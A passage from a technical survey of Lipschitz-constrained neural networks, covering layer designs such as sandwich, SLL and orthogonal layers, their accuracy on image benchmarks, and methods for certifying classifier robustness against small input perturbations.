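Liu and colleagues are right that some targets are steep and that any accurate model of them must be sensitive. If the correct outputs for two inputs at distance d differ by D, a network with Lipschitz bound γ has an error of at least (D − γd)/2 on at least one of them. A bound below the steepness of the target therefore makes some error unavoidable in tasks such as deblurring or fluid flow. Liu and colleagues recommend building knowledge of the problem into the layer instead, as they did with the blur operator in their deblurring model.

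Classification is different because only the largest output matters. Revay and colleagues trained an LBEN on MNIST with γ = 5 and got a test error of 1.81 percent. With γ = 0.2, the error was 7.41 percent. The stricter bound does not force this higher error, because multiplying the first network's W_o and b_y by 0.04 would give a bound of 0.2 and the same predictions. The error rises because the loss function rewards large differences between outputs, and under a tight bound the network can create them only by changing its decisions. However, the network trained with γ = 0.2 was far more robust to attacks, which rescaling the first network would not have achieved.

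The loss of accuracy also depends on how training limits the sensitivity. In the same MNIST experiments, Revay and colleagues tested Lipschitz margin training, which bounds a feedforward network by combining separate estimates for its layers. At the method's strongest setting, the network had a test error of 12.23 percent, and their search still found a sensitivity of 3.10. The LBEN with a certified bound of 1 had a test error of 2.36 percent.

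## Building feedforward networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound

Many feedforward designs, like Lipschitz margin training, limit the sensitivity of each layer separately because this takes little computation. Designs with tighter bounds parameterize the weights so that they always satisfy the LipSDP inequality, as the LBEN does, and use the network's layered structure to keep the matrices small.

### Dividing each layer by its norm

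Spectral normalization replaces each weight matrix W_k with W_k/‖W_k‖. Each factor in the norm product is then 1, and scaling the output by γ gives a Lipschitz bound of γ. Power iteration estimates ‖W_k‖ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W_kᵀW_k. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can leave the normalized matrix with a norm slightly above 1.

The division shrinks all singular values, including those that were already small. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 becomes one with 1 and 0.1, and ten such layers in a row can weaken a signal in the second direction by a factor of 10¹⁰.

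Multiplying the norms also wastes part of the allowed sensitivity. The ramp network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a norm product of 2. With a norm product of 1, a network with one hidden layer can only produce a ramp with slope at most 1/2. Each neuron changes the slope of the output by at most the absolute product of its input and output weights, and these products add up to at most ‖U‖‖W_o‖. The slope of the full ramp changes by a total of 2, from 0 to 1 and back to 0. A deeper network can avoid the loss, since 1 − relu(1 − relu(x)) is the same ramp and all its weights have absolute value 1, but training does not necessarily find such weights.

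Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, measured how close networks come to their Lipschitz bounds by fitting them to a square wave, whose jumps push any model toward its steepest permitted slope. When every layer had a norm of at most 1, each layer reached about 99 percent of its own bound, but the whole network reached only 74 to 77 percent of its bound.

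### Training under the LipSDP inequality

The LipSDP inequality contains products of the multipliers Λ and the weights, so it is linear in the weights only if Λ is fixed. Pauli and colleagues take Λ from a LipSDP run on a network they have already trained. They then use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Gradient descent lowers the loss for the first copy, plus a penalty on its distance from the second.
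2. An SDP solver moves the second copy close to the first while satisfying the inequality.
3. A correction term accumulates the remaining difference and pushes the copies together.

One version fixes γ, and the second copy then satisfies the bound throughout training. The other adds a multiple of γ² to the loss. The MNIST network that Revay and colleagues compared with the LBEN was trained this second way. The penalty lowered that network's certified bound from 96.6 to 8.74 and its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary weight decay gave a similar bound of 9.49 but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Training with the penalty took about 45 times as long as ordinary training.

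In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) removed the SDP solver from the training loop. They subtract a small multiple of log det M from the loss, where M is the matrix that must stay positive definite. This adds a penalty that grows without limit as M approaches the edge of the permitted set. Because M is block-tridiagonal, they can compute its determinant and the required gradients through a sequence of layer-sized factorizations. Λ can also change during training.

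On MNIST, this barrier method took 1.74 times as long as ordinary training, while ADMM took 104 times as long in the same study. The certified bound was 16.7 under a limit of 20, and accuracy was 98.2 percent, compared with 97.8 percent without a constraint. Training under an LMI therefore need not be much slower than ordinary training, at least for networks with about 130 hidden neurons. But the barrier method needs a starting point that satisfies the inequality, steps small enough to stay within the permitted set, and a new factorization at every step. Wang and Manchester consider barriers and projections a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. A direct parameterization needs neither a feasible starting point nor a limit on the step size.

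### The sandwich layer

For a network with two hidden layers and output matrix V, the LipSDP inequality is equivalent to

```
    | γI         −W_1ᵀΛ_1    0           0    |
H = | −Λ_1W_1    2Λ_1        −W_2ᵀΛ_2    0    |  ⪰ 0.
    | 0          −Λ_2W_2     2Λ_2        −Vᵀ  |
    | 0          0           −V          γI   |
```

This is the earlier LMI, rescaled as for the LBEN and with a separate row for V. Any matrix of the form PPᵀ satisfies H ⪰ 0. The difficulty is to choose P so that PPᵀ has zeros in the right places and diagonal matrices in the blocks 2Λ_k. Wang and Manchester's construction amounts to

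```
    | √γ I           0            0           0     |
P = | −√2 Ψ_1B_1     √2 Ψ_1A_1    0           0     |
    | 0              −√2 Ψ_2B_2   √2 Ψ_2A_2   0     |
    | 0              0            −√γ B_3     √γ A_3 |
```

where Ψ_k is a positive diagonal matrix and A_kA_kᵀ + B_kB_kᵀ = I. The diagonal blocks of PPᵀ for the hidden layers are then 2Ψ_k², so Λ_k = Ψ_k². Comparing the remaining blocks gives the weights:

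W_1 = √(2γ) Ψ_1⁻¹B_1, W_2 = 2Ψ_2⁻¹B_2A_1ᵀΨ_1, V = √(2γ) B_3A_2ᵀΨ_2.

Each further hidden layer has the same form as W_2.

The pairs A_k and B_k come from the Cayley transform. For a free square matrix X and a free rectangular matrix Y, let Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY and set

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

I + Z is always invertible because its symmetric part, I + YᵀY, is positive definite. The identity (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY = (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z) then gives AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. In the scalar case with Y = t, A = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and B = −2t/(1 + t²), which trace the unit circle except for the point where A = −1.

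An implementation can treat the network as a chain of identical modules. With h_0 = √γ x, each module computes

h_k = √2 A_kᵀΨ_k σ(√2 Ψ_k⁻¹B_k h_{k−1} + b_k),

and the output is y = √γ B_3h_2 + b_y. The activation lies between two matrices, which is why Wang and Manchester call this a sandwich layer.

Every sandwich layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Suppose two inputs differ by Δh and the activation outputs by Δs, and let q = ΨΔs. The activation inequality, weighted by Ψ², gives ‖q‖² ≤ √2 qᵀBΔh. The squared length of the output difference is therefore

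2‖Aᵀq‖² = 2‖q‖² − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ 2√2 (Bᵀq)ᵀΔh − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖².

The ramp network shows how the matrices interact. With γ = 1 and Ψ_1 = I, its input weights (1, 1) require B_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2. The module's output then passes through A_1ᵀ, which removes the part of the activations that the two neurons share and keeps their difference, the only part that the output weights (1, −1) use. The input and output weights each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, but the formula certifies the exact Lipschitz constant, 1. In the square-wave test, the product of the norms in the sandwich network was 65.9, although γ was again 1.

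Wang and Manchester call the parameterization complete because it can produce every network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality with positive multipliers. Any block-tridiagonal H without negative eigenvalues has a factor P with nonzero blocks only on and just below the diagonal. Dividing those blocks by √2 Ψ_k gives A_k and B_k. The Cayley transform misses some matrices, such as orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1 (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The parameterization still covers every such network because flipping the signs of matching columns in A_k and B_{k+1} leaves the weights unchanged, and some choice of signs always gives matrices that the transform can produce.

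Sandwich networks can represent every network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given γ, but this excludes some networks whose true Lipschitz constant is within that bound. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) is the identity and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the smallest bound LipSDP can certify for it is 2. A sandwich network with γ = 1 therefore cannot have these weights.

For convolutions, the Fourier transform splits the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform into small inverses, one per frequency, as in the monDEQ solver.

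### Residual layers from the same inequality

A residual layer adds its input to its output. Araujo and colleagues found in 2023 which residual layers the quadratic constraints certify. Start from h + Gσ(Kᵀh + b), with matrices K and G. By the S-procedure, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if

‖Δh‖² − ‖Δh + GΔs‖² − 2ΔsᵀΛ(KᵀΔh − Δs) ≥ 0

for all Δh and Δs. The terms in ‖Δh‖² cancel, so Δh enters only through −2Δhᵀ(G + KΛ)Δs. This term can take any sign unless G = −KΛ, which leaves

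Δsᵀ(2Λ − ΛKᵀKΛ)Δs ≥ 0.

With T = 2Λ⁻¹, the condition becomes T ⪰ KᵀK, and the layer is

h − 2KT⁻¹σ(Kᵀh + b).

This is the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). Nothing in it requires an SDP solver, because simple formulas provide a suitable diagonal T. As Kuang and colleagues explain, two earlier designs use particular choices:

- The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues uses T = ‖K‖²I. It is a gradient step on a convex function, with the largest step size that never increases distances.
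- The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert uses T_ii = Σ_j |KᵀK|_ij, the absolute row sums of KᵀK. It has no skip connection and applies the matrix KT^−½, whose norm is at most 1 because T ⪰ KᵀK.

The row sums work because they ensure that T − KᵀK has no negative eigenvalue, by the Gershgorin circle theorem. SLL adds trainable positive numbers q_i and sets T_ii = Σ_j |KᵀK|_ij q_j/q_i, so AOL's T is the case where all q_i are equal. Havens and colleagues showed that these layers and the sandwich layer are special cases of the LBEN.

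### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

If the norm product has to serve as the bound, the network wastes least when every weight matrix preserves lengths. An orthogonal matrix does so because all its singular values are 1. There are several ways to obtain one from free parameters:

- The exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) compute it with a truncated power series.
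- The Cayley transform of an antisymmetric matrix is also orthogonal and takes one matrix inverse. Trockman and Kolter apply it to convolutions at each frequency.
- Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) uses (KKᵀ)^−½K, which requires an inverse square root.
- Björck iteration repeatedly replaces W with W + ½W(I − WᵀW), which moves the singular values toward 1 if W starts close enough to an orthogonal matrix.

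Orthogonal weights are of limited use with ReLU, because ReLU discards the signal of every inactive neuron. If a ReLU network with one input and one output has weight matrices of norm at most 1 and a slope of 1 or −1 at almost every x, its graph must be a straight line. No layer can lengthen a difference, so if any layer shortened one, the slope would fall below 1 in absolute value. Every first-layer neuron with a nonzero input weight must therefore be active at almost every x, which makes that layer linear. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. Such a network cannot represent |x|, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is only 1.

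GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. For any given order of the values, sorting applies a fixed permutation, so it preserves lengths. MaxMin, the version with groups of two, represents |x| exactly when the input and output weights are both (1, −1)/√2, because sorting x/√2 and −x/√2 gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.

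MaxMin is also a convex potential layer. With K = (1, −1)ᵀ and no bias, ‖K‖² = 2, and the layer subtracts relu(h_1 − h_2) from the first entry and adds it to the second, which puts the smaller number first. With K = I, the layer computes h − 2relu(h) = −|h|, which also preserves the length of h. The skip connection restores the part of the signal that ReLU would discard.

### Monotone and bi-Lipschitz layers

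Some applications also need a lower limit on sensitivity, so that different inputs always give clearly different outputs. A map is bi-Lipschitz if, for some positive m and γ,

m‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖.

An invertible network with this property has an inverse with Lipschitz constant at most 1/m. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, build such networks from residual layers of the form

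z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), y = mx + W_oz + b_y,

where W is strictly block lower-triangular. They require

W_o = UᵀΛ and 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ⪰ (2/(γ − m)) W_oᵀW_o.

Substituting both conditions into the activation inequality gives

ΔxᵀW_oΔz ≥ ‖W_oΔz‖²/(γ − m).

The left-hand side is therefore never negative, so the layer is strongly monotone with constant m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of W_oΔz is at most (γ − m)‖Δx‖, so the layer also has the Lipschitz bound γ. A Cayley-based formula again produces all permitted weights. A composition of monotone layers can fail to be monotone, but multiplying the layers' bi-Lipschitz bounds gives bounds for the whole network. Wang and colleagues therefore alternate these layers with orthogonal ones, which change directions without affecting the bounds.

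The forward pass is explicit, but inverting a layer means solving an equilibrium equation. Substituting x = (y − W_oz − b_y)/m into the equation for z replaces W with W − UW_o/m, which has feedback. The new term adds (2/m)W_oᵀW_o to the matrix in the weighted condition. This addition is positive semidefinite, so it cannot make the condition harder to satisfy. Wang and colleagues prove that the equation is well-posed and solve it by operator splitting.

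In a test of the design, a network with slopes limited to between 0.1 and 10 fitted a step function with an error of 0.0685, close to the best possible 0.0677. Two invertible residual networks with spectral normalization had errors of about 0.209 and never became steeper than 4.7.

### Tightness, accuracy and training time

Wang and Manchester compared four designs on the square wave and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For the square wave, the table gives the steepest slope found as a percentage of the bound. For CIFAR-100, it covers the largest model of each kind with a bound of 2, and an attack that could change each image by a vector of length 36/255, the same length as changing a single color value by 36 of its 255 levels.

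| Layer | Square wave, γ = 1 | Square wave, γ = 10 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Parameters | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77.2% | 47.9% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 48 million | 73 s |
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 64.5% | 52.2% | 42.5% | 48 million | 55 s |
| SLL | 99.9% | 67.9% | 54.8% | 44.0% | 118 million | 121 s |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 48.5% | 48 million | 78 s |

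The sandwich layer was tighter and more accurate, but its extra algebra made training take about 40 percent longer than with orthogonal layers. Even its smallest version, with 3 million parameters, reached 54.2 percent. The ranking of the other designs is less certain because SLL used a different architecture and AOL did much better in other studies.

Another measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no change up to a given length alters the class. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, collected results for CIFAR-100:

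| Design | Year | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 43.3% | 29.2% | 11.0% |
| SOC | 2021 | 27 million | 47.8% | 34.8% | 15.8% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | 48.8% | 35.2% | 16.2% |
| CPL | 2022 | 236 million | 47.8% | 33.4% | 12.6% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 43.7% | 33.7% | 20.7% |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 47.8% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
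| Sandwich | 2023 | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | 53.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 21.8% |
| LipNeXt, wider | 2026 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |

The tighter inequality behind the sandwich layer gave no clear advantage in this comparison. SLL was slightly ahead with nine times as many parameters, and the later designs went back to controlling each layer separately. LiResNet estimates the norm of each block by power iteration and penalizes the product of these norms, while BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions. The later designs' gains are largest for small changes to the image. At 108/255, the widest LipNeXt only equals the SLL result of 2023.

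### Networks with billions of parameters

LipNeXt can be large because it keeps matrices orthogonal with less computation. Hu and colleagues store the orthogonal matrix X itself and multiply it by exp(Δ) at each training step, instead of computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters in every pass. Since Δ is antisymmetric, exp(Δ) is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. A large network needs a small learning rate, so Δ is small and a few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + … approximate exp(Δ) accurately enough. The rounding and truncation errors add up, so a singular value decomposition restores exact orthogonality once per epoch.

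LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, up to a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of a fixed fraction of the channels. If that fraction is one half, rotating each pair of channels by 45 degrees before and after the activation makes it equivalent to MaxMin.

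The table below shows results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training times are for one machine with eight H100 processors, and all models used only the original training images.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | 10.5 |
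| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 17.8 |

The billion-parameter LipNeXt trained faster than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LipNeXt can use 16-bit numbers throughout, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need higher-precision complex arithmetic and LiResNet sometimes overflowed in 16-bit training. BRONet reached a certified accuracy of 40.7 percent with synthetic images added to its training data, so more data can replace much of the added size. For changes of length 1, about seven times as long as 36/255, the larger LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 41.0 percent.

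More parameters do not always help. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy for perturbations of length 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic training images, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7 percent ordinary accuracy and 55.8 percent certified accuracy at the same perturbation length.

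### Penalizing the norm product

Kuang and colleagues argue that the norm product is loose mainly when training ignores it. Many sets of weights represent nearly the same function, so penalizing the product can steer training toward weights for which the bound is tight. After each round, their method multiplies the penalty by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks once it is below. The bound may exceed the target during training, so the final weights must come from a step where it does not.

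The method combines this penalty with an activation that replaces each number v with the pair (cos v, sin v). Its derivative, (−sin v, cos v), always has length 1, so no neuron can become inactive. The layer also needs no biases, because trigonometric identities turn a shift of v into a change of the next layer's weights. Dropping the biases removes the information that LipSDP ignores.

On MNIST, this network had the lowest training loss at seven of ten bounds between 10 and 100, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. With ReLU, the penalty method matched the sandwich layer at bounds of about 60 and above, but its loss was 7.5 times the sandwich layer's at a bound of 10, so the tighter inequality mattered most under strict bounds. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for every method and bound, so these differences had little effect on classification.

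The new activation had a clearer advantage when the task was to compress and reconstruct the images using a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. It reduced the error by 12 to 24 percent compared with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method. None of the other Lipschitz-constrained networks improved on PCA by more than about half a percent.

Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, also replace the global SDP with a penalty for each layer. They state that the LipSDP bound equals the product of the layer norms, but this is false in general, as the ramp network with its values of 1 and 2 shows. Their method, RS-LMI, checks each layer only in a few random directions, so even the norm product is a bound only with high probability. On CIFAR-10, RS-LMI gave a bound of 13.6 and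 used 0.24 GB of memory, compared with 60 GB for an SDP-based competitor. On ImageNet, its bound was about 65,000.

### Transformers

Standard self-attention, which relates the words of a text to each other in a transformer, has no global Lipschitz bound. Its scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, so their slopes grow with the input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modify attention and rescale residual connections so that both have Lipschitz bounds, and they limit the norm of every weight matrix throughout training.

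The choice of optimizer mattered because Muon, combined with weight decay of strength λ, keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below 1/λ if it starts there. At each step, weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη, where η is the learning rate, and Muon then adds an update with spectral norm at most η. A norm of at most 1/λ therefore becomes at most (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ. The more common optimizer AdamW has no such guarantee, because its updates can have large norms. Newhouse and colleagues also developed a method that lowers only the singular values near the limit, by applying the polynomials x − αx³ and x + αx³ to all the singular values at once. In their tests, it performed as well as spectral normalization or slightly better.

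A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next symbol in Shakespeare's works with 60 percent accuracy. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, trained on web text, reached 21.2 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained baseline. A constrained model matched the baseline only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

A bound that large gives no useful guarantee, but limiting the weights still helped in practice. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and the model trained without the normalization layers that usually keep transformers stable. The bound combines the worst case for each component, so the true sensitivity may be far lower. No one has yet shown how much of the accuracy gap at a bound of 10 would remain if the bound were calculated more tightly.

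## Robustness certificates for classifiers

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. For a classifier, the bound and the class scores at each input can be used to calculate how much that input can change with the largest score guaranteed to stay the largest.

### From a score margin to a radius

A classifier's output y contains one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest score. Let M be the margin, the difference between the largest and second-largest scores. Suppose class i has the largest score and j is any other class. A change Δx in the input alters y_i − y_j by Δy_i − Δy_j. This is at most √2‖Δy‖ in absolute value, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖Δy‖ is at most γ‖Δx‖. No other class can therefore overtake class i as long as

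‖Δx‖ < M/(√2 γ).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5 and γ = 1, the margin is 0.8 and the radius is 0.566. For an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that length could alter one pixel by 0.566 or all 784 pixels by 0.02 each.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other norms, with 2 replacing √2 in the maximum norm. Chen and colleagues use 2 for every norm, which is valid but makes Euclidean radii 29 percent smaller than necessary.

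The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin M to the Lipschitz bound γ. Rescaling the output multiplies both by the same factor and leaves every radius unchanged, so training has to produce large margins under a fixed bound.

The certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different label. For example, the monDEQ with W = (0, 4; −4, 0) and U = W_o = I has an exact Lipschitz constant of γ = 1. At h = (0, 17) the scores are (4, 1), so the certified radius is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, but the label changes only at a distance of 8.75. Both neurons are active at this input and stay active for any change shorter than 4.12. Within that region the network's sensitivity is 1/√17, or about 0.24, so a local Lipschitz bound would nearly double the certified radius, to 4.12.

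For a Lipschitz network, certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The share that it classifies correctly under every change of size up to ε is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any attack limited to such changes.

### Lipschitz layers inside an equilibrium network

Every monDEQ is an LBEN if γ is large enough, but a larger γ shrinks every certified radius. Havens and colleagues avoid this reduction with conversion formulas that keep the original bound, both for monDEQs and for the feedforward layers they showed to be special cases of the LBEN. A converted feedforward network starts with a triangular W, and further training can add feedback.

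The exact conversion sets the constant ε in the LBEN formula to zero. This is safe because the converted network is already well-posed. Using a small positive ε in later training restores the guarantee of well-posedness.

Havens and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 conversion from an SLL network with four convolutional and two dense layers and trained it for 40 more epochs. All their models have γ = 1. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for input changes of Euclidean length 36/255, 108/255 and 1. It also includes a much larger SLL network from the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

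| Network | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN, random start | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| SLL, small | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| LBEN, converted from small SLL | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
| SLL, 236 million parameters | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% | not given |

Conversion and further training raised certified accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the gain was at most 0.4 points. The comparison does not include an SLL network trained for the same 40 additional epochs, so the gains may come from the extra training rather than the feedback connections. On MNIST, converting a monDEQ with γ = 1 had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 88.6 to 92.7 percent and certified accuracy at length 1 from 63.4 to 73.1 percent.

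The certificate is deterministic and needs only one equilibrium solve per image, but the model is hard to scale. The conversion uses inverses and square roots of convolutions, which turn a 3-by-3 kernel into one as large as the image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting kernel has 1,024 entries instead of 9 for each pair of channels. Havens and colleagues penalized the outer entries to keep the effective kernels small, but they could not extend the method to Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64 images.

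### Interval bounds as a second fixed point

If every pixel may change by up to ε, the input lies in a box between x_lo and x_hi. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. In an equilibrium network the limits must satisfy fixed-point equations of their own:

z_lo = σ(W⁺z_lo + W⁻z_hi + U⁺x_lo + U⁻x_hi + b),

z_hi = σ(W⁺z_hi + W⁻z_lo + U⁺x_hi + U⁻x_lo + b),

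where W⁺ contains the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones. If the resulting limits on z guarantee that the predicted class keeps the largest score, the label is certified for the whole box.

This second problem may be ill-posed even if the network is not. For example, if the input to the neuron with w = −2 and b = 1 varies between −0.1 and 0.1, the true equilibria range from 0.3 to 0.367. The interval equations are z_lo = max(0, 0.9 − 2z_hi) and z_hi = max(0, 1.1 − 2z_lo), which have three solutions. One is the interval from 0 to 1.1, which is valid but very wide. In the other two, the lower limit exceeds the upper limit.

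*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) restricts the weights so that the interval equations always have exactly one solution. Jafarpour and colleagues instead compute each neuron's lower limit using its own lower limit, even if the self-connection is negative. This is valid because the solution of z = σ(wz + r) never decreases as r increases, provided w < 1. In the example, the equations become z_lo = max(0, 0.9 − 2z_lo) and z_hi = max(0, 1.1 − 2z_hi), which give the exact limits. Their condition for a unique equilibrium, μ(W) < 1, also makes the doubled system well-posed, because each of its rows has the same diagonal entry and sum of absolute values as the matching row of W.

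Intervals treat each neuron separately, so they cannot represent the cancellation that makes many monDEQs well-posed. For W = (0, 4; −4, 0) and h = (0, 17), the interval equations allow z_1 to range from 0 to 68 and z_2 from 0 to 17 even when the input is fixed. Plain iteration cycles between these same extremes.

Wei and Kolter report that, with suitable weights, the method achieves certified accuracy in the maximum norm comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) trained equilibrium models with bounds of this kind and certified 35.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 5.6 percent of Tiny ImageNet images against changes of 8/255 in every pixel value, the best result at the time for models with ordinary convolutional and linear layers. They attribute the poor results of deep feedforward networks to interval bounds that grow with every layer.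 An equilibrium model avoids that growth if its interval equations have a solution with narrow limits.

### Verifying a trained monDEQ

A verifier takes a network and an input and tries to prove that no change to the input up to a given size alters the label. Doing this exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so practical verifiers may fail to find a proof even when no such change alters the label.

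Chen and colleagues replace each ReLU with the exact conditions from the section on quadratic constraints, namely that z_i and z_i − v_i are non-negative and their product is zero. For each wrong class, they maximize its score minus the score of the predicted class over all permitted inputs x and all states z that satisfy these conditions. This problem is not convex, but a semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. If the bound is negative for every wrong class, the label is certified. The method works for any of the usual norms, and unlike LipSDP it uses the biases and the particular input.

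Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, developed a faster verifier called Craft. It follows a whole set of states through the solver:

1. Start from the equilibrium of the original input.
2. Apply one Peaceman-Rachford step to the current set, for all permitted inputs at once, and enclose the result in a new set of a simple shape.
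3. Repeat, enlarging the sets slightly if necessary, until the new set lies inside the previous one.
4. Apply more solver steps to make the set smaller, then check the scores.

Once the solver maps a set into itself, that set contains every equilibrium for the permitted inputs, because the solver converges from any starting point and cannot leave the set after starting inside it. The additional steps are safe because they do not move any equilibrium. Each set is the sum of a zonotope (a linear image of a cube) and a box, so Craft can represent relations between neurons that separate intervals miss. With boxes alone, it certified none of 100 test images on an 87-neuron monDEQ.

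The table compares both verifiers on that network, using the first 100 MNIST test images. The network classifies 99 of these correctly, and the times are averages over those 99.

| Change per pixel | Correct under attack | Certified by SDP | SDP time | Certified by Craft | Craft time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1,388 s | 99 | 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1,187 s | 98 | 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 600 s | 30 | 15.8 s |
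| 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 388 s | 5 | 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214 s | 0 | 9.8 s |

For small changes, Craft decides nearly every case in seconds. For changes of size 0.05, the number of robust images could be between 30 and 75.

A global Lipschitz bound does much worse in this norm. The bound for the 87-neuron network is about 109, so certifying a change of 0.05 per pixel would require a margin of 10.9. Chen and colleagues' Lipschitz method certified no images against changes of that size.

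The semidefinite solver limited Chen and colleagues to 87 neurons, while Craft's largest network, a convolutional monDEQ for CIFAR-10, had 800. That network classified only 55 of 100 images correctly. Craft certified 29 of them against changes of up to 2/255, taking 41 seconds per image. An attack left 32 classified correctly, so at most 32 could have been certified.

### Randomized smoothing with reused fixed points

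Randomized smoothing needs no condition on the weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the input many times and takes a vote on the label. If the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under this noise, no change with Euclidean length below

s Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the winner, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network. Since p comes from a finite sample, it also holds only with a chosen probability.

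*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou et al., 2024) applied the method to DEQs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.001. Even if the model gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower confidence limit on p is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2 times s.

Solving 10,000 equilibrium problems per image is slow. The noisy copies resemble each other, so Gao and colleagues start the solver for each one at the fixed point of an earlier copy and run only one to three steps. This makes the votes depend on each other, which invalidates the usual confidence calculation. To correct for this, they recompute a small random sample of the votes with the full solver and estimate an upper limit on the share of winning votes that the full solver would not reproduce. They discard that share before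 computing the radius. For example, if the winner has 9,500 votes and the limit is 2 percent, they count 9,310.

If the solver always converged, a well-posed network would not need this correction, because its equilibrium does not depend on the starting point. But these models have no such guarantee, and a few solver steps may not reach an equilibrium.

The table shows the results for s = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and s = 1 on ImageNet.

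| Data and solver | Accuracy | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
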